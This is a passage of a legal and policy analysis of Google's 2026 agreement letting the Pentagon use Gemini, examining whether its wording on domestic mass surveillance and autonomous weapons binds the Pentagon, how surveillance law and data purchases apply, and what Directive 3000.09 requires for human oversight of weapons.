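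The draft would write the Pentagon's policy on human judgment in the use of weapons into law. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and set up a repository for reports of failures and near misses. It would also require the systems it covers to comply with treaties, the law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's own policies. That would change what "any lawful government purpose" permits, even if Google's contract stayed the same. Using one of those systems in violation of a Pentagon policy would become illegal, although the Pentagon could still rewrite the policy.

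The draft would restrict only some uses. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. A testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival bills by other Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly. So if the draft became law unchanged, it would limit the use of AI in weapons more than in surveillance.

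The committee voted 18–9 to send the bill to the full Senate, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. In July, Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were blocking it because they opposed the war with Iran and the growth in defence spending. The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines. The two chambers would still have to agree on a single text, and either could drop the AI provisions in the process.

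The Senate committee's rules probably did not yet restrict anything the Pentagon did with Gemini by early December, because there is no clear sign that the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act had become law by then. The Senate had still not passed its version in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House's text with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI. On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026) still treated the bill as unfinished in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*.

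## Whether the promise on surveillance and weapons binds the Pentagon

Google asked the Pentagon for contract language on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the signed agreement reportedly contains a sentence on both. As worded in press reports, that sentence probably doesn't bind the Pentagon. Even if it did, a supplier has few ways to make the federal government keep such a promise.

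### From Google's proposal to the signed sentence

On 16 April 2026, eleven days before the signing, The Information described Google's negotiating position. On 28 April it published the sentence on surveillance and weapons, which Reuters repeated but could not verify.

| | Google's proposal, as Kachwala summarised it | Signed wording, as Reuters relayed it |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Language "to prevent" the two uses | A joint statement, opening "the parties agree", that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" them |
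| Surveillance | Domestic mass surveillance | Domestic mass surveillance |
| Weapons | Autonomous weapons without appropriate human control | Autonomous weapons "(including target selection)" without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Google's say in lawful decisions | Not reported | No right to control or veto them |

Google kept the references to surveillance and weapons and the condition about human control. The signed wording on weapons looks slightly broader than the proposal's, because it mentions target selection and adds "oversight" to "control". But the signed language appears weaker than the proposal's, since it advises against these uses rather than preventing them.

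But "prevent" is a reporter's word, and nobody has published Google's draft. Google may have asked for a firm ban that the Pentagon weakened, or it may have offered "should not" from the start. When the deal became public, a Google spokesperson also told Axios that AI "should not be used" for the two purposes. Google was evidently comfortable with the phrase, though the spokesperson may have taken it from the contract. The Pentagon probably wrote the clause on vetoes, since Hegseth had made clear to Anthropic in February that he would not accept a supplier's veto, but the author is not known.

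By 16 April, Google and the Pentagon were discussing a deal for all lawful uses. Throughout March, senior managers had assured Alex Turner that Google's leadership would not sign such a deal, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* cites an unnamed DeepMind researcher, who may be Turner, as having received similar assurances. In February, Turner had pointed colleagues to press reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for its unclassified Pentagon work. If those reports were right, Google had accepted the general standard before the managers gave their assurances, and only the exceptions were left to negotiate.

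Google had a much firmer text available in a 25-page proposal that Turner sent Demis Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment. Under the proposal, the company's AI "won't be used" in systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance, and the company would have a right to know how the government meant to use its systems lawfully. The reported terms of the April agreement include neither an auditor nor this right.

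Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused to give up its "lawful use" standard, but says Google could then have turned down the deal. The Pentagon did concede some wording that year. OpenAI says it got the phrase "minimal refusal rates" removed from its own contract, but that phrase described how a model should behave, and removing it didn't rule out any lawful use. In July, Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth for the changes proposed during Google's talks with the Pentagon, which would show whether Google ever pressed for a ban.

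### What the words commit the parties to

A contract binds a party by giving it duties. A party that fails to perform a duty without a legal excuse breaches the contract, and the other side can then get a remedy, such as money, a court order or the right to end the contract. The Pentagon could therefore breach the sentence on surveillance and weapons only if that sentence gives it a duty.

The words "The parties agree" help Google more than any other part of the sentence. Binding terms often begin this way, and the words make the statement a joint one. Without them, the Pentagon could call the rest a description of Google's own policy. But parties can also agree on a fact or a hope, so whether these words create a duty depends on what follows them.

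"Not intended for" describes a product. Software licences often say that a program is not intended for running a nuclear plant or a life-support machine, mainly to protect the seller if a customer uses it that way and someone gets hurt. The phrase could protect Google in the same way. If Gemini helped an autonomous weapon hit the wrong building, Google could answer a claim by pointing out that the Pentagon had agreed Gemini was not intended for that use, though the wording would not protect the people in the building.

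"Should not be used for" comes closest to a prohibition. In contracts, "shall" normally indicates an obligation and "should" a recommendation. Federal procurement rules define "should" as an expected course of action to be followed unless inappropriate in the circumstances. Those rules mostly don't apply to prototype agreements, but Pentagon contract staff work with them every day. Under that definition, the Pentagon is expected to avoid the two uses but may make exceptions when it sees good reason. The phrase also doesn't specify who must refrain. "The Department shall not use the AI System for" would have made the restriction mandatory and identified who was bound by it.

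The same difference in wording would matter in a lease. If the lease says "The tenant shall not keep a dog" and the tenant gets one, the tenant is in breach, and the landlord can seek damages or perhaps an eviction. If it instead says "The parties agree that the flat is not intended for, and should not be used for, keeping dogs," the landlord can complain that the tenant ignored something they both signed, but would struggle to identify the duty the tenant had broken.

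The lawyer Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, reads Google's sentence the same way. "'Should not' imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon," he wrote on X, as Transformer reported. According to The Decoder, he takes the sentence to mean that such a use would be unwelcome but not a breach. He told Nolan that OpenAI's contract did seem to give "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google's lacked.

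The sentence is also ambiguous because "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes at the end, after both surveillance and weapons. The natural reading is that the phrase applies only to weapons, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it applies to both. On that reading, the sentence would not even advise against mass surveillance as long as people supervised it. Even a firm "shall not" would have left this ambiguity.

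### How the veto clause affects the limits

The other reported clause, as The Jerusalem Post quotes it, provides that the agreement "does not confer any right" to veto or control "lawful Government operational decision-making". Taken alone, the clause is narrower than much of the coverage suggests, because it covers only decisions that are both lawful and operational. It doesn't remove any rights Google has from another source, and it doesn't mention suing for breach or ending the contract.

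The clause denying Google a veto over operations could be compatible with a binding ban, because enforcing a promise the Pentagon made when it signed is different from vetoing an operation.

The clause denying Google control over lawful operational decisions weakens the promise more when read together with "should not". Courts occasionally read "should" as a command when the rest of a document supports it, and Google's lawyers might ask a court to do so here. The Pentagon could reply that an enforceable limit on lawful uses would give Google some of the control that the clause denies it. This argument would not be decisive, because a binding promise is different from a veto, but it would give a court a good reason to read "should" as non-binding.

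The agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", which already excludes an unlawful surveillance programme. The sentence on surveillance and weapons can therefore add protection only against lawful uses, and the veto clause applies to those too.

### What Google could do about a lawful use it opposes

Suppose the Pentagon connects Gemini to a drone system that chooses its own targets, with no officer reviewing the choices, and its lawyers conclude that this is lawful. Suppose also that Google finds out, and both sides agree that the system is an autonomous weapon without appropriate human oversight and control. These assumptions favor Google, which might never learn of a classified use and would probably have to argue over what "appropriate" means.

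Google can object to a use of Gemini, and the Pentagon might listen, but the agreement gives Google no right to block that use. Google has also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

A lawsuit would probably fail for lack of a duty to enforce. Even if the contract said "shall not," suing would be a poor way to stop the drones. Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that a supplier with a complaint under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep working while it seeks relief under the Contract Disputes Act, and the relief is usually money. That law doesn't cover "other transactions" such as the prototype agreements. A supplier under one of those has only the dispute procedures and remedies it negotiated.

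Google's remedies if the Pentagon broke the promise depend on which contract was amended in April. If it was the July 2025 prototype agreement, Google has whatever remedies it negotiated. If it was the November agreement, and that was an ordinary purchase, the Contract Disputes Act would apply. Either way, a ruling could come months or years after the disputed use. Google would also have trouble proving a financial loss, since the Pentagon would have paid for its access and the harm would be mostly to Google's reputation.

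Ending the contract would be a stronger response, if Google has the right to do so. The government can normally end a federal contract whenever it chooses, but a supplier has no such right by default. Under a prototype agreement, a supplier can leave early only on negotiated terms. The April agreement amended an existing contract, so any exit clause in that contract presumably still applies unless the amendment changed it.

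The released documents don't settle whether Google has a right to terminate. The Intercept's report on the 2025 contracts doesn't mention one, but its reporters may have left out a routine clause, and the government redacted many of the pages. The release did not include Google's classified paperwork.

Even if Google had a right to terminate, exercising it would mean withdrawing Gemini from translation and logistics as well as from the drones, and Google would be acting only after the use it objected to. The government might also refuse to let Google withdraw. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. She concludes that termination may not be available in national security work. This concern applies less to Google, because the Pentagon probably doesn't yet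 depend on Gemini as it did on Claude. With other models installed, officials would have less reason to keep Gemini running against Google's wishes.

Google's safest option is to let the contract run out. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, a database entry on the July 2025 prototype agreement, lists 14 July 2027 as both the current and the latest possible end date, which suggests that the Pentagon could not extend the agreement without Google's consent. The entry dates from August 2025, though, and later amendments may have changed the term. In its announcement, which the entry reproduces, the Pentagon estimated that the work would finish in July 2026. If the 2027 date still holds and the April agreement runs on the same schedule, Google would have had to wait more than fourteen months to leave, even had it objected the day after signing.

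Google could decline to renew the contract for any reason, so it would have that choice even without the sentence on surveillance and weapons. It might also withhold newer versions of Gemini before the contract ends, but only if it hasn't promised to supply them, and the reported terms don't cover that.

Gemini could also reach the military through another company's product. Tillipman notes that a separate commercial agreement between the AI developer and that company may then set the terms. If Palantir put Gemini into Maven, for example, Google might have a firmer promise from Palantir than it has from the Pentagon, and be able to enforce it through ordinary commercial remedies. No such agreement is public.

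### The case for giving the sentence some weight

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's language on the two uses "meaningless weasel words", according to Transformer. That goes further than Bullock's point, because a sentence that creates no enforceable duty can still affect how people read the rest of a contract, how officials behave and what the parties agree to next.

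Courts try to read a contract as a whole and avoid leaving any part without effect, so the sentence on surveillance and weapons could matter where another clause is unclear. Suppose the Pentagon asks Google to loosen a filter that stops Gemini from profiling Americans in bulk, and the agreement doesn't specify how much help Google owes. Google could argue that it never promised to assist with a use that both sides had agreed should not happen. The veto clause would be a weak answer, because Google would be refusing to do the work itself, not overruling a government decision.

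This is the most promising legal use of the sentence, but it depends on the wording of Google's duty to adjust the filters. Bullock reads that duty broadly and told Nolan that Google has to remove safeguards that prevent a lawful use. If he is right, the duty leaves no open question for the sentence to settle. The rule against reading a clause as empty doesn't help Google either, because the sentence already has a purpose if it protects Google from liability.

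The political argument is that a signed statement is awkward to ignore. An official who wanted to use Gemini for mass surveillance would have to explain why the Pentagon was doing something it had agreed "should not" happen, and a cleared member of Congress could ask about it. Warren already asked Hegseth in her July letter which safeguards on domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon had agreed to with each of the eight companies.

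The risk of embarrassment would constrain both sides more if people could read the promise, but neither has published it. Google risks more embarrassment than the Pentagon because it has said more in public. Its spokesperson endorsed the "consensus" against the two uses and told the Washington Examiner that Google applies its expertise to areas "like logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance" and defending critical infrastructure. If Gemini were used in an autonomous weapon, reporters would quote those statements against Google. The Pentagon's announcement of 1 May referred only to "lawful operational use", so the department would have much less to retract.

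A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan argued that contracts allowing all lawful purposes set a precedent, so companies would find it much harder to tighten the terms later, when the models are more capable. The researcher is probably right, because the Pentagon's next negotiator will start from a text that Google has already accepted and will have other suppliers to turn to. At renewal, Google could still point to the sentence on surveillance and weapons as common ground and ask for something firmer, or cite a breach of its spirit as a reason to leave.

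This analysis rests on two clauses from a longer document. A definition, a dispute procedure or a policy attached to the contract could turn "should not" into a duty, while another clause could make the sentence weaker than it looks. Bullock likewise warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the assurances in the published ones.

A hidden binding limit is unlikely, however, given Hegseth's January order and the Pentagon's court fight with Anthropic over limits on the same two subjects. If there were a firm ban, Google would also have gained a lot by telling its angry staff about it. On the day of the signing, Kent Walker expressed strong support in an internal newsletter for a consensus "regarding lawful use of AI", as Transformer reported, but his note didn't mention the deal.

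The leaked sentence comes from a single source and could be misquoted. If the agreement actually says "shall" instead of "should", most of this analysis would be reversed. But a misquotation is improbable, because the spokesperson also used the words "should not". Bullock is very likely right about the reported words and probably right about the agreement as a whole.

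## What counts as domestic mass surveillance

The reported wording of the April agreement mentions "domestic mass surveillance" but doesn't define it, and neither does any federal surveillance law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the main law on intelligence wiretaps inside the United States, defines "electronic surveillance" by how the government obtains a communication. FISA doesn't specify how many people must be surveilled for surveillance to count as "mass".

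Emil Michael has argued that AI contracts need no further restrictions because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* objects that such assurances depend on a narrow definition of mass surveillance that excludes records the government buys and Americans' messages it collects while spying on foreigners. At least four activities could count as domestic mass surveillance, and the law treats them differently.

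| Activity | Main restriction | Where the restriction stops |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk collection: taking everyone's messages or call records | FISA and the USA Freedom Act | Does not cover purchases or much of the collection abroad |
| Incidental collection: getting Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners | Procedures that a special court approves each year | No warrant for collecting the American's messages |
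| Buying records from data brokers | The Pentagon's and intelligence agencies' own policies | No court has clearly required a warrant |
| Using AI to combine records already held | The rules for each set of records | No specific law on combining them |

### Bulk and incidental collection

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers called each other and when, but not what people said. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 ended the bulk collection by making the government specify a person, account or device when it demands such records, and Congress later shut the programme down. Most people would call the bulk collection domestic mass surveillance, so the ordinary meaning of the phrase includes records about communications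 as well as their contents.

Incidental collection is more contested. Section 702 of FISA lets intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. If one of them emails a student in Ohio, the agency gets the student's messages too. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other agencies can then search the stored messages for the student's name without a warrant. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to rule that such searches generally require a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case went to appeal.

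In her July letter to Hegseth, Warren confused incidental collection with buying data. She wrote that the intelligence community refers to the Pentagon's commercial datasets as incidental collection. That term applies when an agency gets an American's message because it is watching someone else, whereas an agency can buy a database of Americans' movements without having any target.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued because existing court approvals stay in force until they run out. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, says the latest approval was granted on 17 March 2026 and allows collection until March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that after approvals run out, the government would generally need an order for each target, with probable cause to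 believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Congress appears not to have renewed the section by early December. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, by the government's count, more than 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on material collected under it. Sledge (2026) reports that two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden held out for major reforms.

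Wyden and other privacy advocates have long wanted to require a warrant for searching Americans' messages, but that requirement might miss the searches that language models make easy. The court's 2025 ruling covers searches that use a term identifying an American, such as a name or email address. An analyst could instead ask a model which people in the stored messages seem to be planning a protest, and could get a list of Americans without entering a name or other identifying term.

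### Buying records without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search for evidence of a crime. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this protection to a week or more of location records held by phone companies. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court extended it to shorter periods and to records that apps collect. Police in that case were looking for a bank robber and had made Google hand over data on phones near the bank.

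In both cases the government had compelled a company to produce the data. The majority in *Chatrie* wrote that police intrude on a protected interest when they "demand the information". Agencies maintain that they need no warrant if a company sells them the data willingly. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* says courts have not squarely decided this question.

The agencies' best argument is that the Fourth Amendment does not regulate open market transactions. Rahbar (2022) accepts this point in *Laundering Data* but argues that these purchases violate *Carpenter*. It would be odd if an advertiser could buy a dataset that an intelligence agency could not. But an advertiser cannot arrest people or put them on a watchlist, and the *Chatrie* majority rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by letting an app record where they go. The case for requiring a warrant is therefore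 stronger than before June. Still, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were criminal cases, and a court might hold intelligence agencies to a less strict standard.

The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not revealed how much it buys. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Agencies often describe such purchases as "open source" or "publicly available", according to *Legal Loopholes and Data for Dollars* (2023), although the contracts can run to tens of millions of dollars.

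In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. A new version is part of Senate Bill 4082, which was pending when *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026) described it as a limit on purchases by law enforcement. The final text would determine how far it restricts military intelligence.

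### An example with a million phones

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence unit buys a month of location data on a million phones in the United States. It wants Gemini to work out where each owner lives and works, and whom they know. Nobody has reported that the Pentagon uses Gemini this way.

The unit first needs permission to buy the data. Legal experts told Nolan that current law lets the government buy such data and feed it to AI systems. Their account matches current practice, but it treats an open constitutional question as settled. The Pentagon's own rules are firmer obstacles. Under its 2016 intelligence manual, a senior official must consider how much information is involved and how sensitive it is before some large collections on Americans, according to an article on the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command website. Data counts as "collected" when the Pentagon receives it, according to Techdirt's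 *Pentagon Issues First Update To Domestic Surveillance Guidelines In 35 Years*, so the unit could not avoid the rules by leaving the files unread. The Washington Times (2016) reported a five-year limit on keeping information about people believed to be in the United States.

More detailed rules came in the U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026), issued ten days after Google signed the April agreement. Persistent location data from inside the United States falls in its top category, "Extremely Sensitive". A Space Force unit that wanted the million phones would need:

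- a reasonable belief that the information is necessary for its intelligence mission;
- legal and privacy reviews before the purchase and every year afterwards;
- a written plan for using the data, and access only for named people;
- approval of queries in advance.

A lawyer or privacy official could stop the purchase at several points, but a unit that met the conditions could go ahead with it. The memorandum also lets units ask for waivers and gives them nine months to comply, until February 2027. It covers only Space Force intelligence work, and Pentagon-wide guidance was still to come.

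Once the unit has the data, it can find homes and workplaces with ordinary software, without a language model. If each phone reports its position 100 times a day, the month's data contains three billion points. The software can label the place where a phone spends most nights as home and the place where it spends weekdays as work. If the data has no names, property records can often supply one for the home address. Intelligence agencies did this kind of "pattern of life" analysis before language models, with tools such as Palantir's Gotham. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, therefore overstated the change when he said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical".

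Associates are harder to identify. Software can list phones that are often in the same place at the same time, but the list will mix spouses and colleagues with strangers who take the same train. A language model could read social media posts, reports and other text that the Pentagon holds, and work out that two of the phones' owners sing in the same church choir. Just Security cites studies in which models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and inferred people's political views from text that did not mention those views.

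The model's main contribution is saving labour. If an analyst took half an hour to summarise each phone's record, a million phones would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. If Gemini took ten seconds per phone and the unit could run 1,000 requests at once, it would finish in under three hours. At one cent per profile, the bill would be $10,000. The shortage of secure computing power on classified networks might stretch the hours into days, but Gemini would still be far faster than the analysts. During the Vietnam War, the Army needed some 1,500 agents for a programme that watched protest and civil rights groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

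Some of the profiles would be wrong. A night nurse's phone spends most nights at a hospital, so the software might record the hospital as the nurse's home and the nurse's colleagues as family. An error rate of 2% would mean 20,000 false profiles in a million. Analysts may trust these profiles anyway, partly because they could expect more blame for ignoring a real threat than for acting on a false one.

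The unit could then search the profiles for people who regularly meet a known foreign spy, which is ordinary counterintelligence. It could also use the same data and model to identify which of the million people are likely to attend an immigration protest. Pentagon rules forbid intelligence units from collecting information on Americans solely to monitor lawful protest. But an official could say the purpose was to find foreign influence among the protesters, and the administration has made foreign links easier to allege by designating more foreign groups as terrorist organisations.

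### Whether the agreement would discourage it

On an ordinary reading, tracking a million Americans who aren't suspected of anything is domestic mass surveillance. But a Pentagon lawyer could dispute each word. "Surveillance" might not include the use of data the Pentagon bought, and Just Security describes this as the department's position. "Mass" has no set threshold, and a million people is only about 0.3% of the population. "Domestic" could refer to the people, the place or the purpose, so a search for foreign spies might not count even if every phone tracked was in the United States.

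The ordinary reading is more convincing. People called the NSA's phone records programme domestic mass surveillance even though it too had a foreign intelligence purpose. But the sentence in Google's agreement probably isn't binding, so Google could do little if the Pentagon chose the narrower reading. An official who already thought the project was wrong could cite the sentence in support, but one who saw the project as routine data analysis would have little reason to think the sentence applied. This is because, as reported, it is less detailed than OpenAI's wording on surveillance and doesn't mention purchased data.

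If the million phones were in Berlin, the sentence would not discourage the project. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* objects that AI companies with customers around the world treat non-American users as "acceptable collateral".

### Whether existing law already protects Americans

Michael is right about some of the worst cases. The NSA could not lawfully restart its old phone records programme, and wiretapping an American at home for intelligence normally requires a court order. The Pentagon also has internal watchdogs, including a senior intelligence oversight official who is supposed to have "complete and unrestricted access" to intelligence information, including the most secret programmes, according to FAS's *DoD* (2017).

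The FBI's record suggests that internal controls can work. Its searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures into law in 2024. But the FBI is not part of the Pentagon, and those figures don't cover purchased data. The figures are persuasive because the bureau published them, and the Pentagon could make its own case much stronger by publishing how many Americans' records it buys and how often its staff search them.

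Internal oversight also depends on the rules being enforced. If they let a unit buy a million people's movements, even an inspector with complete access would find no violation. The intelligence agencies' 2024 framework on commercial data gives extra protection to datasets with a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, but Just Security complains that each agency decides what is substantial. The Space Force has partly addressed this by naming persistent location data, though other parts of the Pentagon don't have to do the same.

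Congress could check the Pentagon, but Hegseth has made that harder. CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress* reports that in October 2025 he required most Pentagon offices, but not the inspector general, to get approval before communicating with Congress. In July Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon buys bulk location data and uses AI to analyse it. A public answer would test Michael's assurance better than any general statement about the law.

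If the law already forbids domestic mass surveillance, a binding ban in a contract would not restrict the Pentagon any further, so its insistence on "any lawful purpose" is puzzling. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* infers from that insistence that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance legal. The Pentagon could fairly answer that a ban on something undefined would invite disputes with suppliers over ordinary intelligence work. That is a good reason to define the term, and the Space Force's categories show that the military can write such definitions.

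## What counts as appropriate human oversight of weapons

The April agreement's other named limit concerns autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons and sets a standard for them, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But neither the directive nor the reported contract wording explains what makes oversight or judgment appropriate, and most of the hard cases depend on that.

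### Degrees of human control

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of the directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, determine when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as a person selected the target.

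A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. An officer who sends a missile to destroy six tanks parked by a bridge is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer tells the same missile to find and destroy any tank of that model, it is working as an autonomous weapon.

Public debate more often describes human oversight in terms of a decision loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches a human "in" or "on" the loop to the directive's categories.

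| Common name | What the person does | Category in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Selects or approves each target, or specific group of targets, before the weapon engages | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | Watches the weapon select and engage targets, and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | Sets the task and launches the weapon, then cannot step in | Autonomous |

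Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A missile that locks on to its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make the chosen target the only one its sensor is likely to find. Just Security points out that only doctrine makes such weapons semi-autonomous.

### What the directive requires

When the current version of the directive came out, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). No US law bans autonomous weapons either, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international talks on them have not produced an agreed definition.

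Military officers sometimes believe the rules are stricter than they are. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS called him "simply wrong". In 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive does not require it.

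What the directive does require is that a weapon's design *allow* commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. It also tells them to use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war. For most autonomous weapons, senior officials have to give their approval twice:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review the design. They check that the weapon will stay within the area and time its commander intends, and will otherwise break off or ask for instructions. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review.
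2. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering on the panel. The three look at test results from realistic conditions, operators' training and a completed legal review.

A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review. Emil Michael holds the research and engineering post, so he is one of the three officials who decide whether development can start.

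Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment, or weapons that use certain non-lethal force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need".

The directive also applies only to the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

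These requirements are substantial on paper, but outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply them. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### Whether the Pentagon changed the directive in 2026

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* reported that Hegseth's January AI strategy had "apparently removed" the directive's requirement for human judgment. That is probably too strong, because in June the White House ordered an update to the directive, which would have made little sense if its central requirement had already been removed. A more realistic worry is that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive the directive, since it is not a statute.

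The update was due by 3 September. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published that week, treated the revision as still to be done, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the best guide to the Pentagon's policy, though an unpublished revision may exist.

The June memorandum hints at the direction a revision might take. It requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". That definition would cover a person who watches a weapon and can stop it, and arguably also a team that studies the results of one strike and corrects the software before the next.

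Senator Ruben Gallego worried that haste would weaken the existing safeguards. On 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations from AI "decision support systems". The question matters because the directive exempts systems that are not weapons, which may well include software that only advises an officer.

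Congress has not set a clearer standard. The Senate committee's defence bill doesn't define human judgment, according to NOTUS, and the House version defers more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a separate bill, would extend the rules to AI-enabled systems, but its standard is "appropriate levels of human command responsibility".

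The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) is more concrete. It would require weapons to record target selection data, the system's logic and the operator's actions, so that investigators could later check what the human contributed. It would also require that operators be able to stop the weapon, but only "when appropriate given system design".

### What the words in Google's agreement cover

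The reported clause, as eWeek quotes it, discourages using Gemini for "autonomous weapons (including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control". The words in brackets could be read in at least two ways. They could simply describe autonomous weapons, but then they would add nothing, because every autonomous weapon selects targets by definition. They could also extend the clause to target selection by software that is not part of a weapon.

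The broader meaning is more plausible because it gives the words a purpose. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or specific group of targets "for engagement", which would cover a model that decides which vehicles go on a strike list. On that reading, Google's clause covers advisory software that the directive may leave out. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that official policy should change in a similar way, to count software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

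Whatever uses the clause covers, it allows them where human oversight and control are "appropriate". According to The Decoder, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told The Information that appropriate human oversight need not mean having a person involved between identifying a target and giving the order to fire. Toh wrote *The Business of Military AI* (2026) with Emile Ayoub.

The best argument from the text against Toh's reading is that the clause also requires "control", a word missing from Google's public statement. In ordinary speech, someone who cannot stop a weapon does not control it. But a Pentagon lawyer could answer that the commander controlled the weapon by choosing when, where and against what to launch it. The Pentagon is more likely to apply the clause as Toh reads it. Its directive also uses the word "appropriate" and permits weapons that fire without a person's approval, and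 the reported terms give no one outside the government the power to decide what is appropriate.

The practical meaning of "appropriate", like that of "lawful", could therefore change without any change to the contract, for instance if a revised directive treated after-the-fact monitoring as sufficient.

### Three cases

Suppose first that Gemini ranks 60 suspected missile launchers and an officer approves each one after a five-second look. Because a person has selected every target, a weapon that strikes them would count as semi-autonomous under the directive and would not need senior review. The same would be true if the officer spent an hour on each launcher.

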